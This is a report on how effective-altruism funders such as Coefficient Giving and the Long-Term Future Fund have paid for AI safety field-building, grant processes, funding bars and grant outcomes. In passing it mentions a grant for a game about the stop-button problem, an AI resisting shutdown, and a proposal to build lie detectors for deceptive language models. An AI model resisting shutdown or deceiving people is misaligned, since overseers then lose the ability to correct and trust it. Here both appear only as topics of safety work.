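# How effective altruism funders and support organisations have built the AI safety workforce

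## What field-building is and who pays for it

In AI safety, field-building means bringing people, organisations and infrastructure into the field, rather than doing its research or policy work. Examples include teaching an introductory course and running an office shared by several small research groups. Funders linked to effective altruism have paid for a large share of this work since the mid-2010s. The biggest of them, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), calls it capacity-building.

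Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then try to do it, usually through their donations or careers. Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. Some members are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They reason that people not yet born matter as much as people alive today, that there may be far more of them, and that present choices can change how their lives go. Longtermists therefore rank preventing an early end to human history above most other causes, and many came to see advanced AI as the most likely threat. People can worry about AI without being longtermists, since a disaster in the next ten years would harm people already alive. But longtermism helps explain why these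 donors began funding AI safety early. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a small-grants fund, recalled that few other funders made grants in AI safety when the fund began at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017.

People who work in AI safety try to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Technical researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend and how to notice when they don't. Governance researchers and advocates work on laws, standards and international agreements. Some work for AI companies, universities or governments, and many work for non-profits that depend on donations. A few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025, according to Gertler's career review for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation.

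Gertler argues that an hour of field-building may enable many hours of direct work, and that employers struggle to fill field-building roles because most people with the right skills go into research or policy instead. He also warns that a recruiter can steer someone away from a more useful career or put off a talented newcomer, and notes that some critics think the whole field has done net harm, for instance by drawing attention to how profitable AI could be. Gertler thinks the bad outcomes are much rarer than the good ones, but concedes that it is hard to survey people who never got involved, who would include those driven off by a bad first impression. 80,000 Hours is itself a field-building organisation, so it has a stake in the answer.

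### One route into the field

Tomasz, an invented physics student, joins a weekly reading group on AI risk in his third year. The student who runs it gets training and mentorship from the Pathfinder Fellowship, a programme of Kairos, which has supported university groups since 2024. Coefficient Giving pays for this indirectly through Kairos, which announced that it had raised $50 million from the funder for two years of work.

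Next he takes an online course from BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and helps them look for jobs. Coefficient Giving also funds this step. It gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 for three years of general support, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders updated every few weeks.

An upskilling grant is a stipend that lets a person study or try research for some months before taking a job in the field. A recent graduate might use one to spend six months learning machine learning. A few years earlier, that graduate would probably have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, or to Coefficient Giving, which passed its career-transition programme to BlueDot the following month. BlueDot's Career Transition Grants generally start at $20,000 and go up to $200,000. The application takes about 45 minutes,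 and applicants get an answer in 12 days on average. Manifund found that by 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 95 of these grants for a total of $5.65 million, or about $59,000 each.

Once he has some skills to show, he gets into a research fellowship, where he works on a project for a few months under an experienced mentor. MATS is one of the best-known of these fellowships. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists MATS as a recipient of $289,000 in 2025. The fund organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

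Tomasz also applied to AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme on the same list, for which the fund recommended $200,000. That money went to a different body, Ashgro, Inc., under an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charity of its own, usually for a fee. The charity gives the project a legal home, handles its payroll and accounts, and can lawfully accept charitable gifts for it. Small AI safety projects rely heavily on fiscal sponsorship, and Ashgro is a receiving charity for at least eight entries in that round alone.

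FAR.AI, a research non-profit, then hires him. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the sources of its 2025 funding commitments. Other employers depend more on a single donor. In a September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reports that staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI.

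Coefficient Giving has thus paid towards at least four of Tomasz's five steps. This includes the stipend, because Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a grant to support the programme it handed over. The money is for research only at the last of these steps. A funder could reasonably classify the FAR.AI grant as either research or field-building, and FAR.AI's own announcement mentions both.

### Counterfactual impact and hits

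Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant or programme. If Tomasz turns out to be a good researcher but would have reached FAR.AI anyway, the stipend only made him a little better prepared or got him there a little sooner, and the funder should not count his whole career as its impact.

By Gertler's count, over 7,000 people have come into contact with BlueDot, and close to 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 around 10% more likely to join the field, he reckons, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. This is roughly *N* × *p*, where *N* is the number of participants who entered the field and *p* is the share of them who would otherwise have stayed out. Counting alumni can establish *N* but not *p*, and Gertler's 10% is a supposition. The same alumni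 would amount to about 20 careers if *p* were 2%, and about 400 if it were 40%.

Shared credit and displacement also complicate almost every claim about field-building. If the reading group, BlueDot, MATS and FAR.AI each list Tomasz as a success, one career is counted four times. And if he had not applied, FAR.AI would have hired the runner-up, so what he adds is the difference between what the two would achieve in that post, plus whatever the runner-up does elsewhere. Gertler believes this difference is often significant, because employers may see hundreds of applicants and only a small fraction have what they want.

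Most of the funders accept that they will often get this wrong. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough. He would rate a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, since both prevent 500 deaths in expectation. Funders who follow this approach accept that most grants achieve little because a few large successes may make up for the rest. EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, takes a similar approach. Its Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, promises money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure".

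A portfolio of this kind is hard to evaluate, because a high failure rate doesn't count against it and the result depends on identifying the successes and putting a value on them. Manifund, a platform where people post funding proposals in public, has tried. It runs a regranting programme, which gives chosen individuals a budget to grant onward at their own discretion. In August 2023 four people put $143,000 into starting Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment research organisation to which Coefficient Giving gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* treats the $143,000 like a shareholding, calculates that it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, and notes that this exceeds the $5.2 million spent on regranting to date.

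This is decent evidence that the four spotted something early that a much larger funder later wanted. It is weaker evidence of impact, because the $7.6 million reflects another grantmaker's judgment, which was also uncertain. Manifund also chose the example knowing how it had turned out.

### The main funders

The figures below come from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026. They cover all AI safety grantmaking, including research and policy, because most funders don't publish a separate total for field-building. Staff figures count full-time equivalents working on AI safety.

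| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | unknown | $200M | 18 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 |
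| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30M | unknown | $100M | 11 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | unknown | $40M | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | 27 | $20M | 2 |
| Manifund | Public funding platform with regranting | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | Small grants to individuals and new projects | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 |
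| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | $250M | 3 |
| Astralis Foundation | UK and Swedish pooled fund | unknown | unknown | $100M | 12 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several funders | $0 | 0 | $45M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that began large-scale grantmaking in 2026 | about $0 | about 0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Grant programme of a Berlin foundation | unknown | unknown | about $10M | 2 |

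The known 2025 amounts add up to about $566 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of that, so its figure most needs checking. Manifund reached $409 million by adding two funds in Coefficient Giving's public grants list, $324.3 million for AI and $85.0 million from a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. The two totals differ in coverage. Coefficient Giving says its figure covers technical AI safety, security and field-building, and doesn't mention AI policy, while the public list leaves out some large grants. The 2025 total can therefore only be put at between $350 million and a bit over $400 million. The sources agree better for 2026. Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of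 2025.

The $35 million figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund also roughly matches the fund's own announcement that it recommended $34.33 million in 2025. However, $9.71 million of that was matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient first raises money from other donors, so the firm amount was nearer $25 million. A few million of the total went to subjects other than AI, such as the $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project.

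Manifund acknowledges that several other cells are guesses. Longview's $60 million is based on a staff member's post. The tactical opportunities fund publishes no annual totals. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is extrapolated from a June statement that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and by November it had still not published a list of them. Coefficient Giving's staff count of 75 is also partly an estimate. It includes 43 people who work on its AI grant teams, and the rest is a share of everyone in operations, communications and partnerships.

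Forecasts for 2026 are the least reliable figures. For the summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the compiler doubled the rise in Longview's published running total, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, to get about $350 million for the year. The November figure of $200 million comes from a target in Longview's hiring materials, since taken down. The change to the Long-Term Future Fund's figure is better supported. In the summer the compiler guessed $3 million for 2025, but the fund's grants database has since listed 20 grants worth $1,156,340.

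Some money appears in the table twice. The tactical opportunities fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so up to 30% of Manifund's row may repeat money from another row. Coefficient Giving's support for BlueDot can also be counted again when BlueDot makes grants. Manifund thinks the repeats don't change the overall picture, which is right for 2025, when Coefficient Giving's row was far larger than everything that could overlap with it. The 2026 figures call for more caution. The Long-Term Future Fund's row includes about $2.8 million of its last money, but most of that passes through the first Lightcone Commons round and so belongs in that total too. Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's budget, is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

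### Chronology

- 2015: Effective Altruism Global conferences in Mountain View, Oxford and Melbourne
- April 2016: Karnofsky publishes *Hits-based giving*
- 2017: the Long-Term Future Fund begins
- 2019: the Survival and Flourishing Fund begins
- November 2022: the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses
- 2023: Austin Chen founds Manifund
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving
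- July 2026: Oliver Habryka announces Lightcone Commons
- August 2026: the Long-Term Future Fund closes and EA Funds launches the Transformative AI Fund
- September 2026: BlueDot takes over Coefficient Giving's career-transition funding

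## How the Long-Term Future Fund chose its grants

Over its life, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Coefficient Giving expects to give away more than that total every two weeks in 2026.

The fund began in 2017 with a single manager, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, and a committee replaced him in 2018. Asya Bergal joined the committee in June 2020 and became its chair the next year. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (2023), she recalls that five managers then ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications and $450,000 in grants per round. She replaced the rounds with rolling applications, which she thinks let the fund support good projects that other funders never had the chance to consider. The change also created a lot more work. The fund made 34 grants from 211 applications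 in 2020, and 263 grants from 878 applications in the year to March 2023.

Most managers gave the fund between three and ten hours a week, partly by design. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the fund relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it paid for, such as safety research or running organisations. The fund reasoned that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with that work to understand it deeply, and so find it hard to back a promising idea that others have overlooked.

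The fund had few staff for the number of grants it made. In a public question-and-answer session, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also ran the online forum LessWrong, said it made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. He guessed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 350 to 450 with seven or eight. That is roughly 170 grants per person at the fund, compared with 50 at Open Philanthropy. The comparison makes the fund look a little more productive than it was, since Open Philanthropy's grants were perhaps 10 to 20 times larger and presumably needed more checking.

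### From application to payment

The chair assigned each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its drawbacks, cost and likely benefits. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, guessed that managers made an explicit cost-effectiveness estimate for only 5–20% of grants. More often they used rules of thumb, or asked whether the same money would do more good if spent on grants they considered just worth making. For example, a $90,000 project had to do more good than three of these borderline grants at $30,000 each.

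Managers could back a person without much liking the plan. Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year's work by Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher whose direction he didn't find very promising, because Turner had got more insight out of it than Habryka had thought possible. Managers also tried to account for grants that would change little. Parikh discounted the value of a $72,827 grant for an AI safety workshop in Japan by about three-quarters, partly because the host might have paid for the workshop anyway. In that case, the grant would in effect be paying for whatever the host did with the savings. He didn't claim that the discount was particularly reliable.

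The investigator then scored the application from −5 to +5. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post on its marginal grants, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average exceeded a threshold. The threshold had previously varied between 2.0 and 2.5, but was 2.9 by the time of the post.

Suppose Tomasz, the invented physics student, applies for $25,000 to spend six months studying machine learning. His investigator gives him +4, a second manager +3 and a third +1. The average is (4 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 2.67, so he gets the money if the threshold is 2.5 but not if it is 2.9. If the third manager is too busy to vote, his average is 3.5 and he passes at either threshold. If the third manager thinks the grant is harmful and gives it −2, the average is 1.67, which is below even the lowest threshold.

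So a decision could depend on which managers found time to vote, and by 2023 few did. Bergal writes that only one manager besides herself looked at most applications. She describes the fund changing from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The scores were also rough, and a +4 didn't mean twice the value of a +2. Managers mostly tried to judge how likely an application was to reach the threshold, and took less care over the number when the answer was obvious.

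Managers commonly offered new applicants about 70% of what they would earn in industry. Habryka saw this as a compromise between the risk of losing good researchers to companies and the risk of attracting people who wanted a comfortable income with little supervision.

The Long-Term Future Fund's team also ran the AI Risk Mitigation Fund under almost identical rules, and that fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the last steps of the process. Other reviewers checked each approved grant for problems outside the managers' expertise, especially in charity law, and almost every grant passed. The applicant then signed the paperwork with the grant administrators and received the money. Unusual cases took longest. Grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy could be legally complicated, and they included some of the grants the managers most wanted to make.

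### The funding bar

A fund's bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. A marginal grant is one just above or just below the bar. Donors have reason to care more about marginal grants than average ones, because the best applications would get money without their donations.

The Long-Term Future Fund didn't try to save money from one year to the next, so its bar for funding an application depended on how much it received in donations. In the August 2023 post, Parikh and Linchuan Zhang, a manager who writes as Linch, tried to show donors what different amounts would fund. Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. They then picked applications at random from each of the resulting bands, and Linch altered and blended them into fictional cases.

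| Budget for six months | Threshold | A grant that this budget would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | far above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended theoretical computer science PhD to study failures of advanced models for a year |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher for nine months |
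| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a PhD student to present an alignment paper at a conference |

The computer science PhD was one of the two weakest cases because the fund had already paid for them to learn about machine learning safety, without substantial results. The other was the conference trip, which was cheap, but the managers didn't think the research was particularly valuable.

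Linch described the typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months' funding, either for a project that a mentor likes and the managers don't, or to read and take a course before changing career. The applicant has been to some reading groups or conferences and seems more able than average, but nothing stands out. Linch rated this application just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5, so the fund would probably have paid for it before November 2022 and rejected it afterwards. Signs of exceptional talent or dedication could have lifted it over the higher bar, and evidence of deceit or reckless behaviour would have counted against it whatever the bar.

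In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published ten more fictionalised cases, all narrowly rejected. One researcher had asked for $50,000 to spend nine months building lie detectors for language models. The researcher had two workshop papers and had already received a smaller grant from the fund, which had gone fairly well but was not in the top 5% of the previous year's results. A software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies wanted $50,000, half his old salary, to prepare for technical safety jobs over six months. He had changed career successfully before and helped to run a local effective altruism group. Parikh mentions no weakness in his application, which the fund rejected because it could only afford others that it liked slightly better.

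One reader asked whether the fund could have offered such applicants less money. Paying 80% of the price for the same work raises its value per dollar by 25%, which might be enough to get an application so close to the bar over it. According to the reply, the fund did this fairly regularly, but applicants with other options often found a 20% cut unattractive. The reply to another reader added that grants just above the bar looked much like the ones just below it.

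A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund mixes applications it narrowly accepted with ones it narrowly rejected. They range from $6,000 for someone with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs, to $175,000 for three years of a PhD on how to predict the behaviour of AI systems. The fund's bar measures value for money, and both applications were near it, so in principle the managers thought the PhD was worth nearly 30 times as much as the weekend project.

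These lists are some of the most concrete information any funder in the field has given about its bar for funding, but a donor should read them with some care. The August cases came from a random draw of applications, so a small grant was as likely to appear as a large one. A commenter pointed out that the 5th and 95th percentiles of the fund's grants were $2,000 and $169,000. A fair sample of what a donor's dollar buys would give the larger grant about 85 times as much weight as the smaller one. All three lists were also appeals for donations.

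### The 2023 shortage

The fund became more selective because applications increased while funding shrank. It averaged 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023. FTX, whose founder had been one of the largest donors to these causes, collapsed in November 2022. The fund raised its threshold score for grants from 2.0 to 2.5 that month. Judging by the managers' own scores, 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would have fallen below the new threshold.

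At the same time, the fund was trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. Open Philanthropy stopped giving to it directly and instead offered two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. The fund had to raise $1.75 million from them to receive the full match. In early July 2023, it had $993,000 in reserve and had been spending about $1 million a month.

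The managers then put on hold about 40% of the grants that had cleared the bar, starting with the lowest-rated, and raised the threshold to 2.9. Many of the applications came from people who had just finished SERI MATS (now the MATS fellowship) and needed money to continue research they had begun there. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023) describes these requests as highly time-sensitive and better than usual. Lawrence Chan, who assessed a batch of AI safety applications for the fund, wanted to support between a third and a half of them and thought the fund could use another $2–3 million.

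Some applicants did not know this was happening. One applied at the end of April, emailed twice over the next four months and heard nothing. The fund later apologised. Donors responded to the appeals, and EA Funds reported on 21 December that they had given enough to secure all the matching funds.

### Adverse selection

Applicants the fund rejected could try the new grantmakers and wealthy individuals starting to give in the same area. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, warned these newcomers that experienced funders may have already examined and refused a well-known project that lacks funding, sometimes for reasons they can't make public. Economists call this adverse selection, where the remaining candidates are worse risks than they look because someone who knew more has already taken the good ones.

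To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 10 of every 100 plausible projects have a serious hidden flaw. An established fund investigates all 100, rejects nine of the flawed ones, and turns down 27 of the 90 sound ones for lack of money. Of the 36 projects still looking for a donor, 27 are sound and nine are flawed. A new donor who judges only by the written application now has a one in four chance of backing a flawed project, compared with one in ten before the fund made its choices.

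Linch gives several reasons for keeping rejections private. Managers may have learned something in confidence, and a public explanation takes time and can look like bullying. Other funders might copy a subjective verdict instead of forming their own, and people would be less willing to apply if a refusal could damage their reputation. His anonymised examples include an academic who presented a line of research as new when a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was common, and a researcher who took an earlier grant, produced no results and never explained why. In other cases the managers found credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Some private donors said they had supported a project because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would, when the fund had already rejected it.

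Linch also includes a case that counts against his warning. He had minor worries about one applicant and began to investigate, but then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without making the same checks. As far as he could later tell, none of his worries came true. He also concedes that the managers rejected most projects simply because they didn't think they were worth the money, not because of anything secret. This weakens the warning a good deal, because a newcomer with more money, or with different views about which research is useful, might be right to fund many of those projects.

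Austin Chen of Manifund doubted that his platform should spend much effort on the problem. He compared this kind of grantmaking to investing in very young companies, where missing the one great success is far worse than backing 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that a failed company can only lose the investor's money, whereas a bad grant can do harm, for example by funding an abrasive advocate or someone careless with dangerous information. Chen agreed that this was possible and said it depended on the numbers. If 100 projects include one worth +1,000, four worth −100 and 95 worth nothing, funding them all yields +600. If instead two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, funding them all yields −1,000, and careful screening becomes essential. He suspected that the first example was closer to reality. Neither man had data, and it would be very hard to get any.

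The writer Scott Alexander suggested a private channel where funders could ask each other about applicants. Linch said he was working on something similar, and Parikh added that the fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information semi-systematically for about a year, within the limits of data protection. A commenter called Yellow objected that gossip among funders is no fairer to applicants than a public statement and gives them less chance to respond. Yellow thought that serious misconduct such as plagiarism should be public and that most other concerns should not be shared. Linch decided that he would pass on conclusions about an applicant's character, and expert opinions that another funder would struggle to obtain. He would not tell another funder that a proposal had fallen below his threshold, or that someone had failed to complete a project because of a family tragedy.

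### Slow answers and private grants

The fund took a median of 29 days to answer applications between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over its whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited much longer. Its website promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically in four. During the September 2023 question session, Ryan Carey said the fund was malfunctioning severely, and that donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should perhaps look elsewhere if it couldn't manage the basics.

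The managers disagreed about whether this criticism was fair. Linch thought it was very fair. Parikh didn't, since he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. Habryka blamed a fivefold rise in applications over one or two years, but another commenter replied that this was long enough to adapt. Abraham Rowe, an experienced fundraiser, guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders. He may well be right, but someone deciding whether to leave a job needs a reliable date, and the fund had given people a wrong one. Linch and Parikh both accepted that it should have set more accurate expectations.

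Bergal blamed herself for much of this, but she also blamed the fund's structure. The managers had other jobs and no boss at the fund, and rolling applications gave them many separate deadlines to track instead of one busy period per round. A former manager who commented on her post wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise, which was nearly the opposite of the fund's theory about who makes good grants. EA Funds has since given the successor fund a full-time team.

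Donors also complained that the fund had stopped explaining its grants. The early reports gave reasons for individual grants. In the *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), for instance, the managers said they were supporting Ought, a non-profit that tried out alignment ideas in practical applications, partly because almost all of its money came from two sources. When applications piled up, Bergal dropped the requirement to write such reports and let grantees ask to be left out of the fund's public record. She regretted the loss but thought making more good grants mattered more than adding to public knowledge.

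Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees who had received $1.41 million in total chose to stay private. Most of their grants were for $30,000 or less. Linch was sympathetic to people early in their careers who didn't want a public link to effective altruism, and he suggested letting donors restrict their money to public grants. A commenter argued that this would make no practical difference, because the fund could use other donors' money for the private ones. Linch thought it might make a difference. If 10% of the money goes to private grants and 80% of donors refuse to pay for them, half of what the remaining donors give has to go to private grants, which they may not like.

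### Friends, housemates and recusal

The former manager also made a more serious objection, that the fund "moved money primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision", and gave this as the reason for not returning. Some of this was hard to avoid. The field was small and the fund deliberately chose managers who worked in it, so they were bound to know many of the applicants. EA Funds also filled at least one set of manager posts without a public call. A commenter on the announcement thought that sensible, but asked for open applications the next time EA Funds looked for guest managers.

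Habryka published a draft policy on these conflicts, *Request for Feedback* (2020). Under the draft, managers had to recuse themselves from the vote if the applicant was a close relative, a current partner or someone they had broken up with in the past year. They only had to disclose that they shared a house with the applicant, or that the two were close friends who spent about four hours a month together, and they did not have to disclose ordinary friendships.

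Several readers found this far too lax. One thought that any close friendship or active collaboration should rule a manager out, and another saw little harm in such a rule, since the manager could still tell colleagues what they knew and let them decide. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and that they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The whole committee could spend at most an hour on each grant. If the person who understood the project withdrew, the others would either reject it or take that person's word for it, in which case their vote would only look independent. He also worried that strict rules would punish managers for getting to know promising people. He preferred to disclose conflicts, look for outside references and give the votes of conflicted managers less weight.

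This describes the fund's position fairly, but much of the difficulty came from how the fund was designed. With more time, a second manager could have learned enough to judge the case, and Habryka conceded that recusal might work well in an organisation whose staff could spend hundreds of hours talking to each other. One critic thought the managers without a conflict should do the research anyway, because a policy achieves nothing if it lets the conflicted person effectively decide.

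EA Funds later moved closer to the critics' position on voting. Under a provisional internal policy, managers were by default to stay out of both the discussion and the vote if they had a close friendship, a close working relationship or a shared home with the applicant. They could still give information, as a referee would. A conflicted manager might still take part if nobody else could assess the application properly and no other good grantmaker could take it on. The policy was weaker than Habryka's draft on disclosure. Managers had to tell the chair about a conflict but didn't have to mention it in public reports, so a donor reading about a grant could not tell whether the manager who recommended it was a friend of the recipient.

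## What became of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, and why it closed

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), by the researcher and forecaster Nuño Sempere, is the most systematic public review of the fund's results, but it covers fewer than 3% of the fund's grants. Sempere looked at the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose grantees had at least two years to produce something. He rated 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out another five, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

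| Rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He worked quickly, aiming for "80% of value in 20% of the time". For each grantee he briefly searched Google and two forums where people in the field often post, and he mostly didn't contact the grantees. When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, he replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose the managers gave for it, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed.

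Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), accounting for 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found intuitively disappointing. The true rate could be much higher, at 74% if the six grants he could find little about all went well. He at first assumed that a lack of information meant failure, but when he followed up on a few grants, he learned that some had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find.

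Sempere published two of his assessments as samples. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund deserved only part of the credit, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but said he couldn't measure whether the videos led anyone to do research or donate. The other assessment covered a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who ran a community centre in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists. Matyuhin told him that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online.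 Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, relying largely on Matyuhin's account.

Sempere kept the full version, with a verdict on every grantee, private. He worried that a bad public rating would distress people who had taken a reasonable risk, and that a mistaken one could do them disproportionate harm. He showed it to some of the fund's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful. Keeping it private was considerate, but it means outsiders cannot check 21 of the 23 ratings.

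One reader thought that results as positive as the table's meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk. Another pointed out that the table would be the same even if a single grant, possibly one with a poor rating, had produced 99% of the impact.

Sempere also didn't look at the applicants the fund had rejected, so his ratings can't show whether grantees did better than they would have without the money. He noticed that people who had already done similar work did significantly better than those who hadn't. They are safer choices, but also the most likely to have continued without a grant. Another rater might have scored many of the grants differently, and two years is not long enough to judge a career. The sample also contained only one upskilling grant, which is its biggest gap for assessing field-building.

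### Later checks

The fund grew quickly after those rounds. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that it had made 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, about 14 times as many grants as Sempere had rated. Neither the fund, EA Funds nor any outsider appears to have published a systematic review of how those grants turned out.

Grantees sent the managers progress reports every six months, and the managers used these when the same person applied again. In the fund's early years, one manager planned to do most of his follow-up when grantees reapplied, because a new application gave him a practical reason to look closely. But people who left the field after a disappointing year wouldn't reapply, so he would rarely have looked closely at failures.

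In *Review of past grants*, a 2024 forum post, an outsider called Nicolae asked for a thorough evaluation. One manager replied that the fund had commissioned some work of this kind but been unhappy with the results, and that such work should probably be a priority for the next half-year. Another said better public retrospectives would be near the top of the list if there were more time. Neither reply seems to have led to anything.

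Nicolae's example was a $100,000 grant to Lone Pine Games in July 2022 for a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no sign of the game. The manager who recommended the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect, and said it dated from the peak of FTX-era funding, when good applications were harder to find than money. A colleague thought it might have been better to pay in stages, but warned that agreeing on criteria could double the time spent on an application. *Review of past grants* also mentions numerous other cases, "many even worse", but doesn't list them, so it is evidence about little more than this one grant.

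Even a finished game might have been hard to assess. *Universal Paperclips*, an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, attracted over 450,000 players in its first 11 days, but two people in the same discussion disagreed about its value. One couldn't name anyone who had gone into technical AI safety because of it. The other knew several people who had come across safety ideas through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

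Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* covers how the fund chose its grants, not what became of them. The organisation asks people to pledge part of their income to charity and recommends where to give it. Its researchers spent about ten working days on each fund or charity evaluator they examined, much of it on planning and correspondence. They thought the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process, but recorded its reasoning poorly and replied too slowly. They found no clear reason to prefer either it or Longview's Longtermism Fund, so they recommended both and split their own catastrophic-risk fund's budget equally between them. They also acknowledged conflicts of interest and limited access to information, the latter partly because nobody had set the fund up with evaluation in mind. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists re-evaluating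 the fund among the next priorities, but the fund seems to have closed first.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

GiveWell publishes detailed estimates of how much good a donation to certain global health charities will do. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone did this for AI safety, for instance by estimating how much giving $10 million to an organisation would reduce the risk of extinction.

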